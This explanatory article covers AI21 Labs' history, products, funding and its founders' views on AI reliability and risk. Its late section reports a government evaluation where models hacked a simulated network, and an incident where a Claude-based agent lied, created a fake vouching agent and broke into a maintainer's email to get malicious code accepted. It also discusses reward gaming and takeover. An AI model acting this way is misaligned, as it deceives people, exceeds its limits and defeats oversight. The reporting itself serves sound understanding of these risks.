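# AI21 Labs and its views on AI safety and regulation

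## AI21 Labs from 2017 to 2026: founders, products and money

AI21 Labs is a Tel Aviv company that sells software for running AI agents, which are systems that use a language model and tools to carry out a task in several steps. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, text. Until May 2026, AI21 also sold its own language models, first called Jurassic and later Jamba. It released the Jamba models with open weights, meaning it published their trained numerical values so that others could download and run the models. Its main customers were businesses, and it promised them fewer hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact.

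Yoav Shoham, Ori Goshen and Amnon Shashua founded the company in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Investors valued it at $1.4 billion in 2023. By the summer of 2026 it had about 70 employees, and Shashua was leaving.

### The founders

Shoham worked on agents long before they became a product. He wrote papers and textbooks on agent-oriented programming, game theory and systems of many interacting agents, according to Contrary Research's *AI21 Labs*, an August 2025 profile by a venture investor's research arm. He is a professor emeritus of computer science at Stanford and a former principal scientist at Google. He founded several companies before AI21, and Google bought two of them. In 2017 he led the launch of the AI Index, an annual Stanford report with data on AI research, investment and performance.

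Shashua is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and by far the best known of the three in business. He co-founded Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology that Intel bought in 2017 for $15.3 billion. He became AI21's chairman while running several other ventures, including the digital bank One Zero, which became an AI21 customer. Both Shoham and AI21, in its publicity, have cited One Zero as an example of reliable use, so some of the company's evidence for its products comes from a customer with ties to its chairman.

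Goshen is the entrepreneur among the founders and says he is not a scientist. He trained as a programmer in the Israeli army's Unit 8200, joined the mobile communication start-up Fring in 2007, and two years later founded Crowdx, which analysed data for telephone companies. His wife ran a programming bootcamp with Shoham, and the two men met through her. They became joint chief executives of AI21 and still share the post.

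### From a writing aid to agent software

The company worked out of public view until October 2020, when it released Wordtune, an editor that rewrites a user's sentences to suit their context and style. A companion product summarised documents. Wordtune had about 10 million users by August 2025, according to Contrary Research, but Shoham has maintained that it was never the core of the plan, and the company began turning towards business customers in 2021. The shift was slow, and in its November 2023 funding announcement, AI21 (2023) still presented its combination of models for businesses and applications for consumers as distinctive.

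AI21 released Jurassic-1, its first general language model, in 2021. It was among the largest on the market, and Contrary Research rates its capabilities above those of DaVinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers could build it into their own programs through a platform called AI21 Studio. Jurassic-2 followed in March 2023, according to the Israeli business daily Calcalist. That year the company also sold what it called task-specific models, each of which did one job, such as summarising a text or answering questions from a client's own documents. AI21 reasoned that a business needs only a handful of language tasks and should not have to pay for a model that can do everything.

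In March 2024 Jamba replaced Jurassic. It combined the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with a newer one called Mamba, so that processing long documents took less computing power. AI21 released upgraded versions that August, with support for Hebrew and Arabic, and had reached Jamba 1.7 by summer 2025. It released Jamba Reasoning 3B, a small model for step-by-step reasoning, on 8 October 2025, according to its release notes (AI21, 2025).

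By then the company had shifted its focus to Maestro, which it launched in March 2025. Maestro is orchestration software that selects which models, tools and checks an agent uses at each step. Customers could run it with the language model of their choice. In November 2025 AI21 connected it to the open models hosted by the cloud company Together AI, and on 1 December AI21 (2025) announced that clients could run it inside their own private section of Amazon's cloud, alongside Amazon's model offerings there. AI21's flagship product had therefore stopped depending on Jamba some months before the company stopped selling Jamba.

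### How much money AI21 raised

AI21 raised its last completed round, the Series C, in two parts during 2023. Google and Nvidia invested in August, and *Amnon Shashua*, a Globes interview with the chairman at the time, puts the new valuation at about double the previous one. Intel's and Comcast's venture arms joined in November. AI21 then reported total funding of $336 million since 2017, which means it had raised $128 million before the Series C.

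| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2023 | Earlier rounds together | $128 million | $664 million at the latest valuation | |
| 31 August 2023 | Series C | $155 million | $1.4 billion | Google, Nvidia, Shashua and others |
| 21 November 2023 | Series C, extension | $53 million | $1.4 billion | Intel Capital, Comcast Ventures |
| May 2025 | Series D, reported | $300 million, never closed | | Google, Nvidia |

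The press has reported much larger totals. On 30 December 2025, Globes reported almost $700 million in *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit*. On 7 July 2026, Orbach (2026) reported $636 million in *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים* ("After layoffs of more than 60% of the employees"). Orbach's figure equals the company's own total plus the $300 million of 2025, which Orbach listed as the company's latest round.

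Calcalist first reported the $300 million round on 10 May 2025, under a headline saying that AI21 was "raising" the money, according to the story index on the newspaper's *AI21 Labs* page. Over the following months, a good deal of coverage treated the round as complete. On 1 January 2026, Calcalist's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round* found that it had never been completed and that AI21 had never formally announced it. This is consistent with a press release of 12 June 2025, in which AI21 (2025) still gave its total funding as $336 million, the same figure as in 2023.

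Globes corrected itself within two weeks. Its article *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks*, of 12 January 2026, put the total at no more than $336 million and added that AI21, Nvidia and Google had agreed on the $300 million investment before it fell through. The English version of Orbach's story, Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*, ran on the same day as the Hebrew version and put the total at about $336 million. The lower figure is correct, which means that AI21 closed no funding round in 2024 or 2025, the years in which its competitors raised the most.

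### The search for a buyer

AI21 began to shrink in April 2025, when it stopped developing Wordtune, although the product remained on the market until at least August. Around the same time, a growing number of its senior researchers and executives left for new start-ups. The company had planned to hire 100 people in 2024 but did not do so, and its workforce fell from 260 in 2023 to about 200 by the end of 2025.

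On 30 December 2025 Calcalist's *Nvidia in advanced talks to acquire AI21 in $2-3 billion deal* reported that Nvidia wanted AI21 chiefly for its staff, most of whom held advanced degrees. At that price Nvidia would have paid between $10 million and $15 million for each employee. Globes confirmed the same day that AI21 was looking for a buyer and wanted more than $2 billion, but reported that the other parties were confident they would pay much less. It said AI21 was selling because building ever larger models takes billions of dollars a year for processors and data centres, which the company had no prospect of raising.

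AI21's account of its dealings with Nvidia changed over the next two weeks. Goshen told employees in an internal email that both companies had denied the report of a deal, and that AI21 was in talks with several potential partners, including Nvidia. In the first full week of January, Shashua told Bloomberg that there were talks with Nvidia and others, but that none was close to a conclusion. AI21 then formally denied having held any discussions with Nvidia about an acquisition.

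These statements can all be true. Globes drew attention to the word "acquisition" in the denial. Large technology companies had recently begun hiring a start-up's staff and licensing its product without buying the company, as Google had done with the chatbot maker Character.AI. Talks about such an arrangement, or about an investment, would not have contradicted the denial. No deal followed.

The next potential buyer was Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI work and had already bought another Israeli start-up, Tavily, for up to $400 million that year. The American technology publication The Information reported the talks, and Calcalist's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* followed on 9 April 2026. Nebius had bought Tavily as part of a plan to build a single platform for developing and running agents, so it had an obvious use for Maestro and the people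 who made it.

### May 2026

On Monday 18 May 2026, AI21 told its staff that it was dismissing 110 of its 180 remaining employees. Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* and Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* both carried the company's statement. AI21 would stop selling language models, which it said did not bring in enough income on their own, and put all its resources into "agent optimization", which means finding the mix of models, tools and checks that gives good results at the lowest cost for a given task. The acquisition talks with Nebius had ended, and the two companies had signed a commercial partnership instead. AI21 also announced a partnership with the website builder Wix and contracts worth tens of millions of dollars with customers for Maestro, including Nebius. The contracts' total value was large for a company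 with estimated revenue of about $50 million a year.

A day later, Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* gave a different account of the partnership. Its sources said that Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for the team, a deal known as an acquihire, and that the engineers would move into Nebius's Tel Aviv offices. AI21 denied that anyone had bought the company. It confirmed that it had discussed an investment or a sale, but said the talks had ended in an agreement for Nebius to build Maestro into its cloud services. It acknowledged that it might leave its own offices.

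Both sides' accounts involve a payment by Nebius, but they differ over what the money bought, and the dispute remains unsettled. AI21's public figure covered several customers at once, so it gives no separate price for Nebius's use of the software. AI21 has since carried on under its own name with Goshen and Shoham in charge, which supports its account because an outright absorption would have made this unlikely. But a company can keep its name and leaders while its engineers work mostly for one client, and Calcalist was unsure whether AI21 would remain independent or become a development arm of Nebius.

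The newspapers also differ on Jamba. Calcalist wrote on 19 May that AI21 would halt development of the models. Globes wrote that the remaining research and product staff would keep improving the language models' algorithms as well as Maestro. In its statement, which both papers reported on 18 May, the company said only that it was ending sales, and described the models as a foundation of its expertise. AI21 most likely gave up Jamba as a product line, with no new versions for customers, while its researchers kept working on language-model methods for use inside Maestro. That would be consistent with both reports.

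### The company since the layoffs

AI21's publications after May are about agents. Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of the company's blog, lists three posts from that month. One presents a router, a program that sends each piece of an agent's work to the cheapest model that can do it well. Another describes how AI21 got the top score at the time on DeepResearch Bench II, a test of agents that write research reports. AI21 took reports from seven agents ranked seventh to thirteenth, none of which had scored above 45, and merged the reports pair by pair into one that scored 64.38. The third describes a coding agent that drafts a solution first and uses the draft to decide which parts of the program to read more closely. All three posts are about getting more out of existing models and agents, which a staff of 70 can do without the budget to train a large model.

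In July Shashua told AI21 that he intended to leave the company and its board. He had stepped back from daily operations well before then. In late 2023 he co-founded another AI company, AAI. It has since raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation above $1 billion, the kind of investment that AI21 could not attract.

Goshen and Shoham remain joint chief executives. AI Engineer's *AI21 Labs*, a profile for a developers' conference, describes how the restructuring concentrated the business around Maestro, and treats Jamba as one of the company's lasting technical contributions. The two gave an interview to Globes on 5 November 2026. Gilad (2026) introduced it, in *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה* ("We went through five stages of grief, but in an hour"), by writing that the company had changed its business focus four times since it began. Goshen and Shoham spoke of mistakes, a healthy parting,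 and a new product that Nvidia has embraced. Nvidia has been a shareholder since 2023, so it already had a stake in AI21's recovery.

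## The case for reliable business AI over larger models, and how it fared

AI21 built its business on the view that companies need dependable AI more than they need the most capable AI. In Globes' *Yoav Shoham*, an interview from 30 March 2025, Shoham said that a company that is brilliant 95% of the time and talks nonsense the other 5% is dead.

The 5% does so much damage because it is hard to spot. A language model writes false statements as fluently as true ones, and readers easily miss them in a long text. An employee who has to check every answer saves little time by using the model. A year later, in CTech's *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*, Shoham added that the harm depends on the use. He is an amateur sculptor, and two chatbots had given him persuasive but unreliable answers about a type of stone. That did him no harm, but a similar mistake in a decision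 about surgery or in a summary of a financial report could do a great deal.

If Shoham is right, a developer that serves businesses needs neither the largest model nor a public chatbot that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What a 5% error rate does to a long task

The argument gets stronger when a task has several steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 95% of the time, that the steps fail independently, and that one failure spoils the result. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty. For a twenty-step task to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

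Real errors are rarely independent. If a model fails mainly on a few difficult documents, its errors cluster in the same tasks, and more tasks succeed than the formula implies. An agent may also notice and repair a mistake. Even so, the arithmetic shows why checking is valuable. A check that caught and corrected nine errors in ten would raise the success rate of each step from 95% to 99.5%, and that of the twenty-step task from 36% to 90%.

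Goshen (2025), in *From hype to maturity*, made the same point without the arithmetic, calling accuracy in multi-step work the biggest hurdle to business adoption. He described two existing approaches. A programmer can fix the sequence of steps in advance, which gives control but no flexibility, or a language model can plan the steps itself, which is flexible but unpredictable. He wanted to combine them in software that plans the sequence as it goes while people monitor and adjust it.

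Both founders supported the argument with a figure of 6%, but for different measures. Goshen wrote that 6% of companies had fully integrated AI into their operations. Shoham, citing Amazon's cloud business, said that companies launch only 6% of the AI projects they test. Neither figure shows that unreliability is the cause of the low rates, since high costs or weak demand can also stop a project.

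### How Jamba saves memory

AI21 first competed on model size, with Jurassic-1 in 2021. With Jamba, it competed on the cost of processing long documents, which many businesses have in large numbers. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that mixes two kinds of layer, the successive stages that process a model's input.

Attention layers are the core of a transformer. An attention layer compares each new token, meaning a word or part of a word, with every earlier token, so it has to store data for all of them, and the stored data grows with the text. A Mamba layer instead updates a running summary of fixed size with each token. Its memory use stays the same however long the text is, but the summary loses detail.

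Lieber and colleagues trained small attention, Mamba and mixed models to find out what gets lost without attention. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the attention model scored 84.1, the pure Mamba model 48.8 and the mixed model 90.9. The Mamba model often didn't follow the required format, answering "Very Good" or "3/10" instead of "Positive" or "Negative". A business program that expects one of two labels would fail on such an answer, so the attention layers matter for reliability too. One attention layer for every seven Mamba layers was enough, and a ratio of one to three gave practically the same results.

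Jamba also uses mixture-of-experts. Every second layer has 16 sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks two of them for each token. The first Jamba model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, but used only 12 billion of them for each token. It therefore needed about as much computation as a 12-billion-parameter model, although its hardware had to hold all 52 billion in memory.

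The larger model in *Jamba-1.5* (2024), AI21's follow-up paper, shows how much memory the mixed design saves. It has 72 layers, of which nine use attention. Each attention layer stores 2,048 numbers per token at two bytes each. For a text of 256K tokens (262,144), the calculation is:

2,048 numbers × 2 bytes × 262,144 tokens ≈ 1 gigabyte per attention layer

Nine layers therefore need 9 gigabytes, which is the paper's figure. If all 72 layers used attention, they would need 72 gigabytes. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which uses attention in every layer, needs 80 gigabytes for a text of that length, and Mistral Large 2, from the French developer Mistral, needs 88. The standard data-centre processors in AI21's tests had 80 gigabytes of memory each, so one long document could fill a processor's memory even without counting the model itself.

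The saving made Jamba faster on long texts. With 128,000 tokens of input, the first version produced text three times as fast as Mixtral, a Mistral model of similar size. Jamba-1.5-Large has 398 billion parameters and uses 94 billion at a time. AI21 could run it on a single machine with eight processors by storing most of the parameters in compressed form.

### Jamba's test results

*Jamba-1.5* compares the large model with its two closest open-weight competitors of August 2024. AI21 ran some of the tests itself and took other scores from official sources.

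| Test | Jamba-1.5-Large | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, finding and combining facts in 128K tokens | 95.1 | 66.6 | 23.7 |
| Long novels, multiple-choice questions | 80.4 | 78.2 | 36.9 |
| Long novels, open questions | 34.9 | 36.7 | |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 80.0 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| HumanEval, programming | 71.3 | 80.5 | 92 |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 81.5 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
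| Arena-Hard, difficult user requests | 65.4 | 55.7 | 70.4 |

Jamba led by a wide margin on RULER and still scored 93.9 at 256K tokens, twice the claimed limit of either competitor. But RULER consists of artificial tasks, such as finding a planted sentence. On questions about real novels, Jamba and Llama were almost level. Jamba came last on IFEval, the test in the table closest to AI21's promise to businesses because it measures whether a model does exactly what the user specified. AI21 had made long documents cheaper to process, but the results do not show that Jamba was more dependable than its competitors.

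The design itself earned some recognition. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted a version of the *Jamba* paper. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026), a paper on converting existing models to more efficient forms of attention, cites it alongside later efficient designs from the Chinese developers Moonshot and MiniMax.

### How Maestro chooses a configuration

Maestro is designed to improve reliability from outside the model. According to Contrary Research, a user of the version AI21 launched in 2025 describes a task and its requirements in ordinary language. Maestro breaks the task into steps, checks each step against the requirements, and changes its approach if a check fails and the computing budget allows. It returns the result with a score for how well it meets each requirement and a list of any it misses. The user then knows where to look for errors, which addresses Shoham's complaint that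 they are hard to spot.

By May 2026 AI21 was describing a more ambitious system, which searches for the best mix of models, tools and checks for an agent. An agent with six steps and five candidate models for each step has 15,625 possible combinations of models, even before counting tools and checks, which is far too many to try by hand. According to Calcalist, Maestro predicts the cost and probability of success of different configurations, runs simulations to compare them, and selects the most effective one.

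An invented example shows why the method needs to predict both cost and success rate. Suppose one configuration costs 2 cents per task and succeeds 80% of the time, while another costs 10 cents and succeeds 97% of the time. If each failure costs the customer $5 in staff time, the expected cost per task is $1.02 for the first and $0.25 for the second. If a failure costs only 10 cents, the first is cheaper, at 4 cents against about 10. The best choice therefore depends on what an error costs the customer, which a ranking of models by general ability leaves out. The method also depends on accurate predictions, and a customer with unusual documents may have little past data to base them on.

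In AI21's own 2025 tests, Maestro raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 91.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 88% to 95.2%, according to Contrary Research. This eliminated a little under half of GPT-4o's errors and more than half of Claude's. Contrary Research also repeats the company's claim of accuracy gains of "up to 50%", which fits these results only if it means a reduction in errors. The gains are substantial if they carry over to customers' work, but even the better result leaves an error rate of 4.8%, almost exactly the rate that Shoham considers fatal for a business.

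### The claim of "almost zero errors"

When Globes asked Shoham whether Jamba never made mistakes, he said that AI21 was talking about "almost zero errors" and that its customers had come across almost nothing bizarre. He didn't give an error rate or say how many answers had been checked. Later in the interview he said that all models will always have some inaccuracy, and that this was why he built Maestro.

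Shoham's example was Shashua's bank, One Zero, which used AI21's technology to answer customers. He mentioned two typical questions, what a customer's balance is and which investment would suit them best. The model can answer the first by looking it up in the bank's database. The second has no single correct answer, so an error is hard to define. A system could do well on both without being reliable at the harder work between them, such as summarising a contract.

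The French retailer Fnac is a better example because it has no such tie to a founder. It first used AI21's technology to write product descriptions and then, once it trusted the results, to draft thousands of replies to customers with problems. According to Contrary Research, Fnac also used Jamba 1.6 to classify inventory data, and found that output quality rose by 26% and response time fell by 40%. An unnamed digital bank found that the small version of Jamba 1.6 matched GPT-4o on precision. These are good results for an inexpensive model on narrow tasks, but they are comparisons with other systems and don't show what share of answers were wrong.

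Independent rankings were much less favourable. In August 2025, Contrary Research found two Jamba models ranked 107th and 141st on LM Arena, a site where members of the public vote for the better of two models' replies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 held the top two places. Jamba also missed the top ten for longer queries, which AI21 considered its strength.

Shoham replied that enterprises do not pay much attention to such rankings. He had a point, because a vote for the more pleasing response is a poor measure of whether a bank's answers are correct. His position was also consistent with a warning from Lieber and colleagues a year earlier that benchmarks match real applications only partly and tempt developers to chase impressive numbers. If rankings do not measure reliability, a low rank cannot refute the claim of almost zero errors, but nothing else in the interview supports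 that claim. By spring 2026 Shoham was more cautious, telling CTech that the field was moving towards systems that people can trust but still had a significant distance to go.

### AI21 beside Cohere, Mistral and the frontier developers

Commercially, AI21 most resembles Cohere, a Canadian company that also sells language models to businesses and never depended on a consumer chatbot. The next closest is Mistral, which, like AI21, released open-weight models.

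| Company | Capital raised | Latest valuation | Estimated annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 | $336 million | $1.4 billion (2023) | Below $50 million |
| Cohere | More than $2 billion | $7 billion | About $200 million |
| Mistral | $1 billion by August 2025 | About $14 billion | About $400 million |

The revenue estimates come from Calcalist in May 2026. Its figures for Cohere and Mistral are run rates, which project recent sales over a full year and so make a growing company look larger. Contrary Research cites unverified estimates of AI21's 2024 revenue that range from $57.8 million to $111.6 million. Even the top of that range is little more than half of Cohere's run rate.

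Calcalist also wrote that Mistral had raised roughly $300 million since 2023, which is almost certainly a mistake. Contrary Research had already counted $1 billion by August 2025, when Mistral was valued at $6 billion. Its valuation then more than doubled, so it has likely raised more since.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, had raised far more money than AI21. By August 2025, Anthropic had raised $18.2 billion and OpenAI $58 billion, about 54 and 173 times AI21's total. They were also winning the customers AI21 wanted. According to data from the payments company Ramp, about 32% of American businesses were paying for OpenAI's products in April 2025 and 8% were paying for Anthropic's. Anthropic earned most of its revenue by selling developers access to its models, the same business AI21 was in.

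Latitude, a maker of AI-generated games, used AI21 for most of its premium models. A Latitude executive interviewed by Contrary Research praised AI21's service and the ease of adapting its models, but he thought they lagged behind OpenAI's and found OpenAI significantly cheaper. AI21's strategy could work with a weaker model as long as that model cost less for the work customers needed, but for Latitude it cost more.

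### Why the business failed

Shashua attributes the difficulties of Israeli AI companies in general to a lack of money. Gilad reported in October 2026 that Shashua told a conference that AI demands massive investment, and that many Israeli founders therefore set up in the United States, where the large sums are. AI21 could not match the frontier developers' spending, but it had less trouble turning capital into sales than the totals suggest. Its annual revenue was as much as 15 cents for every dollar it had ever raised, while Cohere's was no more than 10 cents. Growth was the greater problem. AI21's revenue had stayed below $50 million for several years, and investors in young companies pay for growth, so its lack of capital was partly a result of weak sales. Its owners nevertheless wanted $2 billion to $3 billion for it, more than 40 times its revenue, when Cohere and Mistral were worth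 about 35 times theirs.

AI21 blamed some of its difficulties on the war in Israel. Travel, reserve duty and missile attacks must have made it harder to run the company, and AI21's offices were nearly empty because of the fighting with Iran when CTech interviewed Shoham in 2026. Yet AI21 closed the last part of its 2023 funding round six weeks after the war began. The war also does not explain why, during the same years, investors chose to back Shashua's other AI company and Nebius chose to buy Tavily instead of AI21.

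Calcalist gives more weight to the number of products. AI21 kept developing Wordtune for years after it turned towards business customers, while it also built its language models, a developer platform and Maestro. OpenAI and Google ran consumer and business products side by side, but they had the staff and money for it. For a company of at most 260 people, this was probably a serious mistake. Working on so many products would have slowed all of them, but it does not explain why customers preferred other companies' models.

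The thesis contributed more to the failure, although its diagnosis has held up well. In November 2026, Gilad reported Shashua's view that AI's rapid gains in mathematics had not yet spread to software, physics and chemistry because those fields lack a way to verify an answer completely. A computer cannot check a business report the way it can check every step of a formal proof. Cohere's growth also shows that a company could sell models to businesses without first winning over the public.

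AI21 mistakenly expected businesses to buy a separate, smaller model for its reliability. Larger models improved and became cheaper, and Contrary Research cites a June 2025 survey by the investment firm a16z in which enterprises were moving towards closed models for that reason. Maestro further weakened the case for Jamba by making OpenAI's and Anthropic's models more accurate, so a customer who accepted AI21's argument about reliability could act on it without buying AI21's model.

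## What AI21's founders say about AI risk and regulation

Shoham told Globes in March 2025 that he worried about AI being "too dumb", not too smart, because it can do amazing things and then produce complete nonsense. AI21 built its business around this weakness. He presented his views on the future of AI as his own, and AI21 does not appear to have taken a company position on whether AI could threaten human survival.

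### What worries Shoham

According to Calcalist's *AI will become another employee*, Shoham told an industry conference that a 5% error rate is acceptable for a student but would be catastrophic for a doctor. He also predicted that AI agents would work beside people as employees and carry out transactions themselves. If he is right about both, the danger will grow as organisations hand over more decisions to AI, even if the models get no worse.

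In April 2026 Shoham used the same weakness to argue against two popular forecasts. He told CTech that people who expect AI to make programmers unnecessary and people who expect it to destroy humanity both assume that its potential is unlimited. One limit he pointed to is a lack of understanding. Someone who understands multiplication has a short procedure that works for any two numbers, while someone who has memorised the answers can only repeat them. A person who understands a subject can also explain how they reached an answer, whereas a language model often produces an explanation afterwards that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Shoham concludes that a model that mixes correct answers with nonsense does not truly understand its subject.

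Shoham doesn't claim that these limits are permanent. His argument against the extreme forecasts is about current systems, so it gets weaker as they improve. He said in 2025 that nobody knows whether machines can rival human intelligence. He guessed that they would make people more capable over the next 20 years, and that in 200 years or so the question would be where the human ends and the machine begins. He also told CTech that the hype about AI was somewhat excessive in the short term but might prove insufficient over the next decade.

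He told Globes that AI's ability to imitate people's voices and faces really scares him, because people can no longer trust that a familiar face on a screen is real. He also fears the erosion of the shared information on which liberal democracy depends, because people receive more information than they can check and a growing part of it is deliberately misleading.

A cloned voice deceives people because the imitation is good. A fraudster can make a hundred calls with it and profit if one succeeds, so the tool doesn't have to be reliable. Shoham's own example shows that AI too unreliable for a bank to use can still be very useful for defrauding the bank's customers.

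### The disagreement with Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI. Shoham knows and respects him but thinks predicting the death of the human race is "a stretch". He also told Globes that artificial neural networks are far simpler than the brain. That is true, but a system simpler than the brain can still outperform people at some tasks, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic.

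Hinton repeated his warning in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he said that superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people, is closer than he had believed, and that nobody knows how to control it. His main concern is that an intelligent system need not share people's goals. He compared people supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reported that a month earlier he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

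Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, spoke at the same event. He called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". His reason was that this kind of training rewards a model for getting a good score, which it can sometimes do without helping anyone.

Shoham and Hinton are worried about partly different things. Shoham is concerned with whether AI gets its work right, and Hinton with what it would do if its goals differed from ours. They disagree about whether the errors that make AI unfit for a bank would also prevent it from doing harm on a huge scale. Shoham's reply to the extinction forecast works only if those errors would prevent such harm. Hinton's warning requires only that a system be capable enough and have the wrong goals, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

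### The evidence from late 2026

Shoham's description of the models still holds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when each had to succeed consistently across a family. The weakest model scored 18.6% on that measure.

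Scattered errors would explain most of the drop among the best models. If a model is right 96% to 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 85% to 92% of the time. None of the top five models failed every time in any family. They could solve these problems but did not always do so, which is very close to Shoham's complaint.

The figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but much of the business work that AI21 wants to improve involves text. The test also gave the models no outside tools or checks, which Shoham proposes as a remedy.

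A week later, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided strong evidence that such errors do not make AI harmless. The institute, a British government body, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no way in left on purpose. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

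*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. A task that long has so many steps that a model with even a small error rate would almost never have finished if every mistake had ended the run.

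Feedback probably explains the difference. An intruder who tries a password or a flaw in a program finds out at once whether it works, and can try something else if it doesn't, whereas someone who asks for a summary of a contract gets no such signal if the summary gets a clause wrong. An attacker also loses little by failing. If an attack worked only 20% of the time, for example, ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. In *AI ‘prompt and pray’ hasn’t cut it in the enterprise*, Shoham (2025) blamed slow adoption by businesses on the serious consequences of errors, which do much less to hold back a criminal.

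Still, the result falls well short of showing that AI could take over. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The sample is also small. A model with a true success rate of only 78% would succeed twelve times out of twelve in about one in twenty such experiments.

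The missing defenders matter most for Shoham's side of the argument, because an AI that had to stay hidden would face the same problem as a bank. If each action carried a 1% chance of exposure, the AI would get through 200 of them undetected only 13% of the time. Unreliability might well prevent a takeover, but only if people notice the first failures and act on them, and this protection shrinks as models make fewer mistakes.

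Neither test measured what a model does when its instructions conflict with its limits. Christiano gave an example from another of the institute's evaluations, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. According to Field, when a human maintainer got in its way, the agent lied, set up a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email.

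The agent was unreliable because people could not count on it to stay within its limits, but it was competent at deception. This kind of unreliability makes AI more dangerous, and even a low rate matters at scale, since an agent that respected its limits in 95% of tasks would break them in 50,000 out of a million tasks. Shoham is right that people should not trust these systems, but he is wrong to treat their unreliability as a reason to doubt that they could do enormous harm. Christiano's three-year estimate needs further evidence, since one evaluation can't show how often agents behave this way or whether they could keep it up against organised resistance.

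### Shashua's view of superintelligence

Shashua now sounds more impressed by AI's abilities than Shoham does. In *Approaching super-intelligence*, an interview Globes published on 2 December 2026, he discussed the run of mathematical proofs by AI systems that autumn. Claude had just proved Valiant's hypothesis, a conjecture from 1979 about the limits of computation. Shashua said no human mathematician would have thought of using the tools Claude chose. He compared the moment to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program whose moves in the board game Go struck experts as alien.

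Shashua meant "alien" as praise, though Hinton had used the same word that autumn as a warning. Shashua also said that mathematics has enormous practical consequences because all science rests on it. If models can find ideas that no human would, it is harder to argue that their lack of understanding will keep them below human ability. But such ideas are harder to trust in fields such as physics and chemistry, where, as Shashua has acknowledged, nobody can verify an answer completely.

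These remarks are Shashua's own and aren't evidence of AI21's position. He had told AI21 in July that he intended to leave, and by December Globes described him as gradually reducing his role there. He was spending most of his time on his other AI company, AAI, now called doubleAI. It sells AI for difficult technical work, so he has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is becoming a great scientist. Shoham has a similar interest in people believing that AI needs checking.

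### The deployment principles of 2022

AI21's most specific statement about how developers should behave dates from 2 June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) presents a joint recommendation by OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. All three companies' names appear on OpenAI's *Joint recommendation for language model deployment*, the standalone version, so it counts as a company statement. It contains seven recommendations for developers:

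- Publish rules of use that forbid material harm, such as spam, fraud and fake grassroots campaigns. The rules should name the areas that need extra scrutiny and ban high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics.
- Enforce those rules, for example by limiting how fast customers can use a model, filtering content, approving applications before launch and monitoring for unusual activity.
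- Evaluate models thoroughly, reduce bias in the training data, and train models to avoid unsafe behaviour.
- Document known weaknesses, such as bias or a tendency to write insecure code, and give safety advice for each model and use.
- Build teams with varied backgrounds and ask for opinions from a wide range of people.
- Publish lessons about safety and misuse so that other developers can learn from them.
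- Treat everyone who works on the models with respect, including the people who review their output, who should be able to opt out of a given task.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the initiative. Percy Liang, director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, called it a first step and wanted more voices from universities, industry and civil society. He thought the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. His concern was reasonable, since the three developers behind the initiative had written the rules for their own industry. The rules included no deadlines, pass marks, outside inspection or requests to governments.

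The recommendation also fits hosted models better than open weights. The three companies based it on their experience of selling access to models on their own servers, though they hoped it would be useful for other kinds of release. A developer can monitor or cut off customers who use its servers, but not people who have downloaded the model. When AI21 released Jamba's weights in 2024, it gave up much of its power to enforce rules of use, though it could still evaluate the model and publish its weaknesses.

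### Goshen and Boettcher on governance

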